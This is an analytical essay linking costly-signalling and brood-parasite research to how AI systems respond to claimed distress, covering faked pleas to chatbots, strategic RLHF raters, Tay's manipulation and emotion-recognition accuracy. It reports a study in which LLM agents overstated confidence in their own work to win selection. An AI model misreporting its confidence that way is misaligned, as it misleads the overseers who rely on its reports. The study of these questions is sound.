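A costly signal is not always an improvement. Suppose half of all children are needy and an honest signal reduces a child's gain by 0.2. After counting the signal and the parent's loss, a needy child gains 0.5 and a healthy one nothing. If the parent gave to every child without any signalling, a needy child would gain 0.7 and a healthy one 0.2. The parent's average gain would also rise from 0.05 to 0.075. In this example, requiring the signal helps only if fewer than a third of children are needy.

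### Partial honesty and cheap honesty

Many real signals fall between free and expensive. Suppose one child in ten is needy and a signal costs 0.1, which is too little to keep healthy children quiet. If parents help every child that signals, healthy children start signalling too. If all of them do, parents stop giving, and children gain nothing by signalling. Kane and Zollman describe a hybrid equilibrium between these extremes, in which needy children always signal, healthy ones sometimes do, and parents respond to only some of the signals.

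In the example, parents are indifferent between giving and refusing when the share of needy children among those signalling is (d − kb)/(k(a − b)), or 20 per cent. Healthy children are indifferent between signalling and silence when parents respond with probability c/(b − kd), or 50 per cent. Out of 1,000 children, all 100 needy ones signal, along with 400 of the 900 healthy ones. Parents respond to half the signals, so 50 needy and 200 healthy children get the resource, while the other 50 needy children signal truthfully and get nothing. A signal still carries some information, since it raises the chance of need from 10 to 20 per cent, and silence shows that a child is healthy.

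Kane and Zollman also compared how easily the two kinds of signalling evolve. They drew 1,000 random sets of values under which costly honesty is stable and started each from 1,000 random mixes of strategies. Strategies that did better than average then spread over 10,000 generations. In almost half of the games, hardly any starting mix led to honest signalling. The hybrid outcome evolved considerably more often in games with less costly signals. It also prevailed in the vast majority of games that offered children both a low-cost and a high-cost signal. These frequencies depend on drawing every value evenly between 0 and 1, a choice justified only by convenience. But they undermine the assumption that a population will reach full honesty just because full honesty would be stable.

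Another objection is that honest signals may cost their senders little. The derivation above assumes that signalling costs every child the same amount, c, but the upper limit on c applies only to needy children and the lower limit only to healthy ones. If a true signal costs nothing and a false one would cost at least 0.2, honesty is stable and no child incurs a cost, because the healthy children stay silent. Redondo and Parejo-Pulido (2026), in *Effectiveness of multi-component, dynamic begging displays as honest signals of nestling hunger*, describe a general shift in the field, with theorists now explaining honesty more by what cheating would cost than by the costs honest signallers incur.

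The same issue arises in Charles Godfray's influential model, also from 1991, in which need varies by degrees and the parent decides how much food to give. Chicks in poorer condition beg harder because they gain more from extra food, as *Escalated begging does not compromise nestling health* summarises the model. Számadó, Czégel and Zachar (2019) write out the model in *One problem, too many solutions*. In Godfray's own numbers, the parent loses 0.08 for each unit of food it gives. The parent gives the chick's gain half the weight of its own loss, so it wants to stop feeding once the next unit is worth only 0.16 to the chick. The chick gives the parent's loss half the weight of its own gain, so it wants more food until the next unit is worth only 0.04 to it. For a chick whose condition is 3 on the model's scale, the parent would stop at 0.98 units and the chick at 1.44.

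Begging can remove this conflict if each further unit has a cost to the chick of 0.12 in effort or risk. The chick then also stops at 0.16, the sum of 0.04 and 0.12. Earlier theorists had concluded that the cost must always be proportional to the parent's loss, as it is here, where it is one and a half times as large. Számadó and colleagues showed that this holds only if the cost of begging does not depend on the chick's condition. Otherwise, a cost proportional to the chick's own gain works equally well, as does any weighted mixture of the two. There are therefore infinitely many honest equilibria, and in some of them the cost is negative for certain chicks. A biologist cannot tell whether begging is honest from its cost alone, but has to compare that cost with the parent's loss and the chick's gain.

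Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2025), in *Maynard Smith revisited*, go further and conclude that the Sidney game gives no incentive for honest signalling. They had two reinforcement-learning programs play it for 500 rounds, and ran this 1,000 times for each set of parameter values. When the two players were closely related and the donor lost little by giving, the donor learned to give every time in 94.6 per cent of runs, and the beneficiary's most common strategy was not to signal. When they were less closely related and the donor lost a lot by giving, the donor learned to keep the resource in 97.1 per cent of runs. But in these runs the beneficiary was either always in need or never in need, so signalling could not convey any change in need. The experiment confirms that learners can settle on always giving or never giving, but it is poor evidence about what they would do if need varied.

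### An AI that reads typed distress

An AI that acts on typed distress is responding to a signal that is almost free to send. With the airline chatbot that can waive change fees, writing that one's father is dying takes a few seconds, so c is roughly zero. The passenger probably cares little about the airline's revenue, so messages would be honest only if c were at least b, the value of the waiver to someone who doesn't need it. If the fee is 100 euros, asking would have to cause nearly 100 euros' worth of trouble. No airline would want that. Without that much trouble, the model predicts that either anyone who knows what to write will get a waiver or nobody will.

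The airline may even see both outcomes in turn. Suppose that at first most people who plead are telling the truth, and the waiver works well. Then somebody posts the successful wording on a travel forum. The share of true pleas falls until the airline withdraws the waiver, and then even a passenger whose father really is dying has to pay the fee.

In this model, false displays matter little if the chatbot only answers sad messages more gently. A gentler reply takes little from anyone else, so d is close to zero, the condition kb < d fails, and the chatbot has no reason to refuse anyone. False displays do damage when the help is scarce or risky, such as a refund, a place near the front of a queue, or an exception to a safety rule. For a safety exception, d includes harm to people outside the conversation.

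Many people would feel too guilty to invent a dying father to save 100 euros. Guilt falls only on liars, so it can deter false claims without burdening honest people, though it varies from person to person and a program that writes pleas for its owner may have none. Designers can add other deterrents, but a uniform one may deter the wrong people. A 40-minute form is a nuisance to a calm fraudster and may be impossible for somebody in a crisis. In the example, if the form reduces a needy person's payoff by more than 0.7 and a healthy person's by less than 0.2, only the healthy apply. Checks on identity or evidence look more promising because they can make false claims harder without making true ones much harder.

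Language models already exaggerate in their reports when doing so benefits them and carries no penalty. In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), model agents reported how confident they were in work they had already done. When the system selected agents by these reports, average reported confidence was 0.218 higher than with a neutral request, and 95.8 per cent of eligible agents crossed the cutoff for selection. Payments that rewarded accuracy reduced the rise to 0.070, but 51.6 per cent still crossed the cutoff. These agents overstated confidence rather than distress, but an assistant that asks for help on a user's behalf would have the same incentive to exaggerate.

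### When help produces the need

In the Sidney game, a child's need is fixed before the game starts. The economist James Buchanan's 1975 essay *The Samaritan's Dilemma* studies a case in which recipients can influence their own need. A helper wants to relieve hardship, and a recipient decides how hard to work at avoiding it. The table shows the structure with simple scores, with the helper's score first.

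| | Recipient makes an effort | Recipient makes no effort |
|---|---|---|
| Helper gives | 4, 3 | 3, 4 |
| Helper refuses | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the recipient does, the helper scores higher by giving. The recipient can foresee this, and so makes no effort, which scores 4 instead of the 3 that effort would bring. The helper then scores 3, but would have scored 4 if the recipient had made an effort. A helper who could credibly threaten to refuse would get that 4, because a recipient who expects no help does better by making an effort. But the threat is hard to believe, since carrying it out hurts the helper as well. FEE recounts Buchanan's example of a teacher returning exams, for whom raising one complaining student's grade is easy that day but brings more complaints later.

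Better detection of false displays does not help here, because the hardship is real. Byrnes describes the same problem in observing that people who gain from sympathy have a reason to become truly upset. The helper needs resolve. According to ProMarket, Buchanan worried about lasting harm to both Samaritans and the people they help.

Scholars disagree about how general the dilemma is. Sescon, in *The conditional altruist and the Samaritan's dilemma*, finds that it arises only where help substitutes for the recipient's own effort, and disappears where help makes that effort more productive. The dilemma would therefore apply to a homework assistant that supplies finished answers, but less to one that explains a step the pupil has already attempted. *Altruism and Strategic Courage. Inside Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma* adds that the dilemma arises only if the altruistic helper also minds helping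 someone who gives nothing back.

*Sado-Masochism in Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma. A Constitutional Perspective* denies that a sufficiently altruistic helper faces a dilemma, because no other outcome would make one party better off without making the other worse off. The scores in the table support this, since moving from 3, 4 to 4, 3 lowers the recipient's score by a point. Whether that settles the matter depends on what the scores measure. If they measure satisfaction, a companion app and a user who has stopped calling her friends may both score well. If they measure wellbeing, her lost friendships count too, and the recipient's 4 may be much too high.

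An AI has an advantage over Buchanan's Samaritan because its developers can settle its policy before anyone asks for help. Training the AI on how relieved each user feels at the end of a chat removes this advantage, because it rewards the AI for giving in.

### Many people with claims on one AI

The models so far have one sender and one giver, but most AI systems serve many people with competing wishes. Among birds, competition seems to make begging less honest. Bebbington and Kingma (2017), in *No evidence that kin selection increases the honesty of begging signals*, accept earlier evidence that begging tracks need less closely in species whose chicks have more siblings. In their own analysis of 63 species, they found no evidence that chicks beg more honestly when they are more closely related to future siblings. If that is right, appealing to users' concern for one another may also be a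 weak defence against exaggerated need.

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that learns what several people want by watching them and then acts for the benefit of all. The robot and its users no longer have the same goal, because each user wants the compromise to move her way. Under a common learning method, which matches the average of what people demonstrate, a user can easily compute the best exaggeration by multiplying her own target by the number of people and subtracting everyone else's contributions.

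For example, three flatmates share a heating system that is set to the average of the temperatures they say they need. Two say 18 degrees. The third wants 22, but if she says so, she gets 19.3. If she says 30, she gets exactly 22, because (18 + 18 + 30) / 3 = 22. The others can retaliate by claiming to need 5 degrees, and soon the requests are poor evidence of how cold anyone is.

Gibbard's theorem, a 1978 result about collective decisions, limits what better design can achieve. Roughly, a procedure that never rewards strategic behaviour must be a lottery over rules of two unattractive types, those that allow only two possible outcomes and those that let a single person choose. Fickinger and colleagues escape the theorem by making people live with the results of their own demonstrations, so that a person loses something by giving a false one, much as a chick loses something by signalling.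 In a vote with three voters and three options, the share of possible preferences open to manipulation falls from a third to a ninth once voters care as much about the direct result of their own choice as about the final decision.

Fickinger and colleagues apply the idea to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from tweets in 2016. Pranksters taught it to make racist remarks in under 24 hours. Fickinger and colleagues argue that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where such remarks have consequences. It's harder to see how to do this for pleas, because someone can type that she is desperate when she isn't, whereas demonstrating a job requires doing it.

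Raters who train a chatbot can exaggerate too. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats them as strategic once they understand how developers combine their ratings. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two raters. It is easier to follow if one rater cares only about warmth and the other only about brevity. Answer A scores 1/2 on both qualities, while answer B scores 3/4 on warmth and 0 on brevity. If both raters are truthful, A wins with a total of 1 to B's 3/4. But if the first rater pretends to dislike brevity as much as she likes warmth, A's total falls to 1/2 and B wins. She then gets 3/4 instead of 1/2, and the other rater gets 0 instead of 1/2.

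They prove that a single strategic rater can, in the worst case, reduce the total benefit from nearly its maximum to almost zero. Preventing manipulation can also reduce the benefit. A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting, and in the worst case any such method achieves at most 1/n of the best possible total, where n is the number of raters. Their partial remedy replaces averages with medians. In the heating example, the median of 18, 18 and 30 is 18, so the third flatmate gains nothing by exaggerating. The remedy is only approximately strategyproof, because the system has to estimate preferences from noisy choices, and the guarantee requires that a policy can vary each quality independently of the others.

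Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, remove the gain from exaggeration with a rule that counts only which side each person takes on each question, not how strongly the person feels. They show that ordinary training on pooled ratings approaches such a rule if raters answer with perfect consistency. Kleine Buening and colleagues reached a seemingly contradictory result because they examined methods that estimate the strength of each rater's preferences, which raters can overstate.

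Ignoring strength is a serious loss for a care-based objective, which is meant to respond to those who need help most. Suppose nine users of a shared chatbot would each gain 1 point if it joked more, and a tenth, who is grieving, would lose 20. Counting sides would favour the jokes by nine to one, even though the group would lose 11 points overall. Weighing the scores would protect the grieving user, but it would also give the other nine a reason to exaggerate how much they value the jokes. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the loss from ignoring strength has no upper limit in principle. The loss was limited in their data on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, because such lopsided conflicts did not arise.

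## What experiments on animal parents show about exaggerated signals

The models of begging assume that parents respond to signals in the way that serves the parents best. Real birds follow cruder rules, and experimenters have found artificial displays that draw a stronger response than real ones. Brood parasites, which lay their eggs in other species' nests, exploit the same weakness in the wild.

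### A red rod and an oversized egg

An adult herring gull has a yellow bill with a red spot near the tip. A newly hatched chick pecks at the spot, and the parent brings up food. In 1950 the ethologist Niko Tinbergen and his colleague Perdeck published experiments that compared how much chicks pecked at a series of model heads, each slightly altered. *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus* (Ross-Smith, 2009) recounts that models with a long, narrow bill drew unusually strong pecking, but the most effective object was a long, thin red rod with three white rings near its pointed tip, which barely resembled a head. Tinbergen called such an object a supernormal stimulus, a term that now covers any artificial or exaggerated stimulus that draws a stronger response than the natural one.

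Parent birds respond to the wrong eggs, much as the young bird in the gull experiment responds to the wrong thing. Herring gulls, oystercatchers and greylag geese all respond more strongly to eggs of particular sizes or colours than to normal eggs. Tinbergen and his students offered plaster dummy eggs to small songbirds whose own eggs were pale blue with grey dapples. The birds preferred a bright blue dummy with black polka dots, which was so large that they kept sliding off it.

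Nobody is sure why the rod works. Tinbergen and Perdeck suggested that a chick crouching in the nest first sees its parent's bill from below, which makes the bill look narrow and the spot long. *Tinbergen revisited* (ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues, 2009) repeated the tests of beak colour, but Ross-Smith found no earlier test of this explanation for the rod. She hatched 31 lesser black-backed gull chicks in an incubator, so they had never seen a parent, and showed them a head in profile, a head from below and the red rod, in random order. The results gave the old explanation little support.

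She found some evidence for another idea, that the rod looks like food. Her chicks tended to choose food items that shared its stripes, colour or thinness. The idea also fits an earlier experiment by other researchers, in which chicks called to realistic heads but stayed almost silent while pecking hard at rods. Still, she could not rule out that the preference is an accident of the chick's nervous system.

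### Why a response can peak outside the normal range

Natural selection can only shape an animal's responses to things it meets. Suppose hungry chicks call up to 20 times a minute, and a parent does well to make one feeding trip for every ten calls. A parent that follows this rule at any calling rate will raise as many young as one that ignores calls beyond the first 20 each minute, because no chick calls more often than that. Selection therefore favours neither rule. If the birds happen to have the first one, anything that calls 60 times a minute will get three times as much food as the hungriest real chick. Yudkowsky's smile recogniser has the same problem with molecular smileys.

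Biologists call a preference hidden when nothing reveals it until the right stimulus appears. Laughing gull chicks may have such a preference, since adults of their species have no markings on their bills. Hailman, in *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks at Models of the Parental Head*, used Tinbergen and Perdeck's method of counting pecks at coloured cardboard heads. According to Ross-Smith, laughing gull chicks aimed at the bill tip on models of their own species, but on models of the American herring gull they also aimed at the red spot. Researchers have also produced exaggerated preferences that served no purpose in simple simulated neural networks.

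Learning can have the same effect, which psychologists call peak shift. Suppose that a bird gets food for pecking a disc 5 centimetres wide and nothing for pecking one 4 centimetres wide. A standard explanation is that it learns an attraction to the first and an avoidance of the second, and that both spread to discs of similar size. With invented numbers:

| Disc | Attraction | Avoidance | Net response |
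|---|---|---|---|
| 4 cm (no food) | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 5 cm (food) | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| 6 cm (never seen) | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 7 cm (never seen) | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The bird responds most strongly to a disc it has never seen, because that disc resembles the rewarded one and is further from the unrewarded one. The response falls again at 7 centimetres, so a supernormal preference can favour change in one direction without increasing indefinitely.

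Experience can also correct a response. In Ross-Smith's tests with chicks from wild nests, the youngest chicks pecked readily at flat cardboard heads. Heavier chicks, which were probably older and knew their parents better, pecked less at the flat models and more at three-dimensional ones. A chick is corrected this way several times a day, because real bills deliver food and other objects mostly don't.

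### A cuckoo that sounds like a brood

A common cuckoo chick pushes the host's eggs and chicks out of the nest and grows much bigger than any of them would have. It needs about as much food as the brood it replaced, but it has only one mouth to show the parents. Davies, Kilner and Noble reported in 1998 that the chick compensates with its calls. As *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) summarizes it, a single cuckoo's calls stimulate Eurasian reed warbler parents as strongly as those of a whole brood of warbler chicks.

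A cuckoo chick's call indicates fairly accurately how much food it needs, but misleads the warbler about whose chicks need the food. A warbler that could measure hunger perfectly would still feed the cuckoo, so measuring need more accurately would not protect the warbler.

Some parasites' calls also prompt more feeding from birds that have no history with them. When researchers played the calls of shiny cowbird chicks to house wrens, a host species, and great tits, a non-host species, both fed their young more often. Red-winged blackbirds brought more food in response to the calls of common cuckoos than to those of brown-headed cowbirds, whose chicks share the nest with the host's. Madden and Davies found in 2006 that cuckoo chicks learn through experience to call differently with different hosts, which gets them more food.

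### When cuckoo calls made parents feed less

Tian and colleagues expected the same effect in barn swallows, which common cuckoos rarely use as hosts. At their site in north-eastern China, cuckoos had laid in 62 of 373 nests of the main local host, the Oriental reed warbler. An earlier search of 349 swallow nests found no cuckoo eggs, although from 2021 the team saw one case a year in a nearby village.

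The researchers fixed a speaker within 30 centimetres of each swallow nest when the chicks were about 12 or 13 days old, and filmed the parents for an hour under each condition. The speaker was silent for one hour. In the other hours it played the calls of swallow chicks, cuckoo chicks from warbler nests or, in 2023 only, a cuckoo chick from a swallow nest. The team tested 17 nests in 2019 and 28 in 2021. In 2023 they tested 48 nests with silence, 43 with swallow calls and 45 with each kind of cuckoo call.

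The parents fed their chicks less often when they heard cuckoo calls, and the effect was stronger in males. In the table, p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the calls had no effect.

| Comparison | Male parents | Female parents |
|---|---|---|
| Cuckoos from warbler nests, against silence | Fed less (p < 0.001) | Fed less (p = 0.037) |
| Cuckoos from warbler nests, against swallow calls | Fed less (p < 0.001) | Fed less (p = 0.013) |
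| Cuckoo from a swallow nest, against silence | Fed less (p < 0.001) | No clear difference |
| Cuckoo from a swallow nest, against swallow calls | Fed less (p = 0.020) | No clear difference |

Tian and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference between the sexes, neither of which they tested. Males, which have larger brain regions for song, may recognise the foreign calls better, or females may make up for what their partners stop bringing.

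The design has several weaknesses. Silence always came first, so the later drop could partly reflect an hour or more of disturbance at the nest. The analysis considered playback order, but it could not fully separate the effect of order from that of silence, because no nest had its silent hour later. The comparison with swallow calls avoids this problem because the recordings were played in random order, but they differed in loudness. At 2.5 metres the swallow calls averaged 65.8 decibels, the cuckoos from warbler nests 62.3 and the cuckoo from a swallow nest 59.5. Parents might simply respond less to quieter begging. Both comparisons are therefore imperfect, but neither flaw alone would explain both results.

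The recording of a cuckoo from a swallow nest also came from a single bird. The team recorded it for 14 minutes on a mobile phone when it was about 20 days old, while the other cuckoos were 12 days old. The results from this cuckoo might therefore reflect the individual chick, its age or the phone. Extra swallow calls did not clearly change how often the females fed, so the set-up may have been poor at detecting an increase.

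Even with these doubts, the experiment counts against the idea that exaggerated begging works on any parent. Tian and colleagues conclude that the cuckoo's call suits its usual hosts and may backfire with others. Recordings from West Africa fit that view. Redondo, Engelbrecht and colleagues (2026), in *Host‐Specific Vocal Similarity in Fledgling Levaillant's Cuckoos and Babblers in West Africa*, measured 2,552 sounds from young cuckoos and the young of their host species. When cuckoos lived with the main local host, the brown babbler, a computer classified 90.9 per cent of the short calls they gave between feeds as closer to that host's calls than to any other host's. Cuckoos living with a less common host showed little or no such match. The calls that cuckoos gave while taking food did not specifically match their own host's, and adult babblers mostly ignored the begging. Redondo and colleagues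 think the resemblance may help a cuckoo to be tolerated in the group, which is a weaker effect than making adults feed it.

### Magpies that feed strangers

Great spotted cuckoos lay their eggs in magpie nests, and some fledglings get food from magpies that did not raise them. Soler, Pérez-Contreras and colleagues (2014), in *Great Spotted Cuckoo Fledglings Often Receive Feedings from Other Magpie Adults*, investigated how common this is. They caught 15 fledglings in southern Spain, released seven where they had caught them and moved eight an average of seven kilometres away. One bird in each group died. The seven moved birds that survived could not yet feed themselves, so magpies that had never seen them must have fed them.

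The team then marked adult magpies and watched who fed whom. Strangers provided 43 per cent of the observed feedings. Every magpie seen feeding a cuckoo from another nest had raised only cuckoos that year, but these magpies came from just five territories.

An exaggerated begging call does not seem to be enough on its own to make magpies feed young cuckoos. Young cuckoos beg louder and longer than young magpies, so Soler and colleagues tested whether their begging acts as a supernormal stimulus. They placed a stuffed cuckoo and a speaker playing begging calls near 56 groups of magpies. Adults accompanied by their own young attacked the model in 70 per cent of trials and never brought it food. Those accompanied by cuckoos attacked in 19 per cent and brought food in 23 per cent. If the call overpowered any magpie that heard it, both kinds of adults should have responded more similarly.

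Soler and colleagues suggest that a magpie with its own young nearby can compare a cuckoo with them. The stuffed-cuckoo test cannot prove this, because the team did not assign the magpies to groups, and magpies that raise cuckoos may differ in other ways. But earlier work by the same team supports the idea, since magpies fed young cuckoos less often if they had raised them alongside magpie chicks. A parasite that gets rid of the host's young may therefore gain more than their share of the food, because the host then has no young of its own for comparison.

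### Defences and their errors

Hosts can defend themselves against parasitism before any chick begs. *Cuckoo Hosts Fine‐Tune Their Egg Rejection After Experiencing a Parasitism Event* describes birds that attack approaching cuckoos and others that nest close to people, where cuckoos are less likely to lay. Many hosts throw out foreign eggs, and some arrow-marked babblers desert clutches that contain one. A few hosts discriminate after the eggs hatch. The bay-winged cowbird feeds young screaming cowbirds, which look and sound like its own fledglings, but refuses to feed young shiny cowbirds, which look and sound different.

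Each of these defences can go wrong. A bird that deserts a nest by mistake loses its whole clutch, and one that throws out the wrong egg loses a chick it could have raised. How much this matters depends on how common parasites are. Suppose, using invented error rates, that a host throws out nine in ten cuckoo eggs but also throws out one of its own eggs in one unparasitised nest in twenty. Among 1,000 warbler nests with the parasitism rate that Tian and colleagues report, this behaviour would save about 149 clutches and lose 42 eggs. If cuckoos laid in only one swallow nest in 350, it would save about 12 eggs per 1,000 nests and lose 50. A bird that rarely meets a cuckoo might therefore do better to accept every egg.

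Learning makes defences more flexible. The title of the study on fine-tuning indicates that hosts adjust their egg rejection after a cuckoo has laid in their nest. *Host learning selects for the coevolution of greater egg mimicry* (Xu, Servedio and colleagues, 2023) concludes that learning favours hosts that accept less variation in their eggs, but also parasites whose eggs are better copies.

Learning can also entrench a mistake. Soler and colleagues argue that each time magpies breed, they form a new idea of what their young look and sound like. A pair that raises only cuckoos bases this idea on them, and may then feed any cuckoo that begs.

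### What exaggerated begging costs the chick

Begging could harm a chick by using up energy, attracting predators or taking food from its siblings. The harm to siblings hardly limits a cuckoo's begging, because a cuckoo has no relatives in the nest. Experimenters have mostly looked for harm from energy use, and their results conflict.

*Escalated begging does not compromise nestling health* reports on 58 spotless starling chicks that researchers took from 29 nests in central Spain and hand-fed for two days. The two siblings in each pair heard the same recorded feeding call, but one got food as soon as it opened its beak, while the other had to keep begging for another 30 seconds. The chicks that had to wait begged for an average of 97 seconds an hour and their siblings for 26.5, compared with about 59 in wild nests. Both groups ate the same amount.

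The researchers then compared 14 measures of health, including weight, a stress hormone, immune function and damage from reactive oxygen, and found no clear difference between the groups in any of them. This makes it unlikely that begging caused great harm over two days, though the margins of error are wide enough to allow small effects.

Soler, Ruiz-Raya and colleagues (2014), in *A Long-Term Experimental Study Demonstrates the Costs of Begging*, had found the opposite in house sparrows. They made some chicks beg for six minutes an hour over five days, while their siblings begged for less than ten seconds an hour and received the same number of larvae. The chicks that begged more had weaker immune responses, apparently from the first day. Their body condition fell behind after 48 hours, when the starling experiment would already have ended. They also used more energy over the five days.

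The sparrows begged nearly four times as long per hour as the starlings and for more days, so both results could be right. But the sparrow team also stimulated the hard-begging chicks six times an hour and the others only twice. The starling researchers argue that such extra handling can by itself stress chicks and weaken their immune systems. They kept the stimulation equal, so theirs is the better test of ordinary exaggeration. An experiment that combined equal stimulation with five days of hard begging would help settle the matter.

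Begging that takes little effort can still be honest if faking hunger puts a chick at a disadvantage, but that disadvantage is hard to measure because full chicks do not readily beg. Neither experiment measured the risk from predators or the harm to siblings.

### What carries over to AI

If an AI responded to typed distress as automatically as the mothers Hinton describes respond to crying, people could exploit it as easily as a cuckoo chick exploits a reed warbler.

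The reasons why animals' responses peak outside the normal range can also apply to AI systems. People who rate chatbot answers may prefer a warm answer to a curt one, and a reward model trained on their choices may score a gushing answer higher still, even though the raters never saw one. Only tests on a particular model can show whether it behaves this way. The swallow results are a reason not to assume that it does, since a display that works on one receiver can fail or backfire with another.

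Differences between receivers may protect birds more than they protect AI systems. A cuckoo call that works on reed warblers may not work on swallows, or even on every reed warbler. Millions of people may use copies of the same AI model, so a plea that works on one copy will probably work on many others. Someone looking for such a plea can also try thousands of wordings in a day.

Host birds adapt over generations, but developers can change a model within weeks of discovering that a particular plea fools it. They can also give it the kind of comparison that seems to help magpies, for example by showing it how often other users have sent the same story. But a model that learns from its own conversations could end up like the magpies that raised only cuckoos if most of the pleas it learns from are false.

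The birds are a poor guide to what should count as a mistake for a care-based AI. Evolution favours care for relatives, so feeding a cuckoo is a loss for a warbler however hungry the cuckoo is. A care-based AI is supposed to help strangers, so helping someone in real distress who has no special claim on it may be right, unless doing so takes help away from somebody who needs it more.

These experiments are also a poor guide to cases where a carer causes the signals it responds to, because a reed warbler gains nothing by making a chick beg. A cuckoo has to work with the warbler's existing responses, whereas a company that sells a companion app decides which displays its AI will respond to, and it can profit when lonely users keep coming back.

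## How well machines can read distress and wellbeing

An AI would be harder to exploit if it could tell real distress from an imitation. Affective computing, the field that builds machines to recognise, simulate or respond to emotion, has produced programs that classify faces, voices and messages by emotion. Their test scores can be misleading, because a program may match the answers in its test set and still be wrong about how people feel.

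### What the labels describe

A program that reads emotion from video typically locates the face, tracks movements such as a lowered brow, and matches the pattern to an emotion. Programs that analyze speech use pitch, loudness and pace, or a neural network that finds its own patterns in the sound. Programs that analyze text, including chatbots, use the words and their context. Sensors can add heart rate, sweating or gait, though a fast pulse may come from fear, joy or climbing stairs.

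In each case the program learns from examples that already carry a label, and the label can be any of three things.

| Label | Where it comes from | What a high score establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Posed emotion | A researcher asks an actor to look or sound afraid | The program recognises how actors perform fear |
| Observer's judgement | Viewers, listeners or readers guess what the person feels | The program guesses as other people do |
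| Self-report | The person says what she feels, at the time or later | The program predicts what people say about themselves |

Self-report is the closest signal to wellbeing, but it is still only a cue. It is also scarce. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) reports that large collections of emotional speech typically include only observers' labels, not the speakers' own.

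### Faces

In 2019 the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed research on whether faces reveal emotion. They found that people express the same emotion with different facial movements, that similar movements accompany different emotions, and that researchers had not adequately documented the effects of context and culture. A scowl may mean anger, concentration or poor eyesight. Companies were then experimenting with software that tracked job applicants' faces during interviews. Barrett and her colleagues warned that such software might detect facial movements but not their psychological meaning (*Emotion-Detection Applications Built on Outdated Science, Report Warns*, Association for Psychological Science, 2019).

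For a later study of actors, Barrett reasoned that if scowls had evolved to communicate anger, famous actors should scowl when they portray anger and at no other time. But Northeastern University's *You can't determine emotion from someone's facial movements* reports that the actors made various faces for the same emotion, and that similar poses did not reliably express the same one. So even a program trained only on posed faces has no single pose of fear to learn.

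The review predates models that process pictures, sound and words together, and so can use context beyond the face. Their results on emotion are uneven. *Multimodal Large Language Models Meet Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Reasoning* (2025), a survey, found that general-purpose models without extra training did worse than specialised video programs, and that models tuned for emotion narrowed the gap. One of the tuned models, Emotion-LLaMA, correctly classified 59 per cent of a set of film clips before it had trained on any of them, including 76 per cent of the sad clips but only 3 per cent of the fearful ones. After training on similar clips, it classified 77 per cent of the set correctly, and 44 per cent of the fearful clips. A developer who looked only at the overall score could easily miss the weakness on fear, one of the emotions that matter most for detecting distress.

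Some errors in such tests are in the labels used to score the models. *MultiEmo-Bench* (2026) reports that people may prefer large models' answers to a dataset's emotion labels, and its researchers relabelled the images so that each could have several emotions. This makes the test fairer, but the people who prefer a model's answer are still observers.

### Felt and acted emotion in speech

El-Tawil and colleagues measured the gap between what observers hear and what speakers feel. They trained programs on observers' labels for part of a collection of about 150,000 podcast segments and tested them on two other collections. In one, people gave unscripted monologues of about two minutes and rated their own feelings immediately afterwards. In the other, actors performed conversations and rated their feelings after watching the recordings.

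The ratings used two scales, activation (from calm to excited) and valence (from negative to positive). The score was the concordance correlation coefficient,

CCC = 2s_xy / (s_x² + s_y² + (m_x − m_y)²)

where s_xy is the covariance of the program's ratings and the true labels, s_x² and s_y² are their variances, and m_x and m_y their means. A score of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it drops if the program rates everybody too high by the same amount. The table gives the scores for a program that used sound to judge activation and one that used text to judge valence.

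| Recordings and scale | Agreement with observers | Agreement with speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Unacted monologues, activation | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| Unacted monologues, valence | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| Acted conversations, activation | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Acted conversations, valence | 0.41 | 0.39 |

In the monologues, the program predicted fairly well how excited a speaker would sound to others, but it could not predict how excited she said she was. Human listeners had the same trouble. Agreement between their labels, averaged over each monologue, and the speakers' own ratings was −0.18 for activation (how excited the speaker felt) and 0.35 for valence (how positive she felt). The text program scored 0.32 for valence, nearly as high as the listeners, so more training on listeners' labels would probably add little.

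El-Tawil and colleagues think the closer match in the acted recordings probably arose because the actors rated themselves after watching the recordings, which made them observers of their own performances. The recordings therefore don't prove that acted emotion is easier to detect than felt emotion. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would need actors to rate themselves on the spot.

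The language model gpt-oss-20B scored monologues from 1 to 5 for personal significance and separately predicted their valence. Its agreement with the speakers on valence was 0.8 for monologues that scored 5, 0.49 for those that scored 4, and near zero for those that scored 1 or 2. People in a crisis usually talk about something that matters to them, so a detector may do better with them than it does on average. The significance scores are provisional, since the researchers checked only a tenth of them by hand, for obvious errors. The speakers in this study also had no reason to lie, and an invented story like the airline passenger's about a dying father would presumably score 5 too.

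### Feelings in text

Chatbots have to judge emotion mostly from text. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, collected 729 social media posts from 123 people in the United States, who marked which of 27 emotions each of their posts expressed or labelled it neutral. Five language models and a set of human readers then labelled the same posts. Some of the readers matched the post's writer in age group, gender and race.

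| Reader | Share of the author's emotions found (recall) | Share of the reader's labels that were right (precision) |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 50% | 38% |
| People similar to the author | 29% | 38% |
| People unlike the author | 24% | 36% |

These are averages across the emotions. The models found more than the human readers did, but readers similar to the author matched or beat the models on grief and sadness, the emotions a care-based system most needs to recognise. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may well score higher. No reader can detect a feeling that the author left out of the post.

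The writers' labels for their own posts are also imperfect. Writers marked the emotions they thought a post expressed up to a year after writing it, so the labels record what they remembered expressing more than what they felt. There was also more agreement among the models than among the human readers. A company that gets the same answer from three models about whether a user is in despair should therefore be careful about treating this as independent confirmation.

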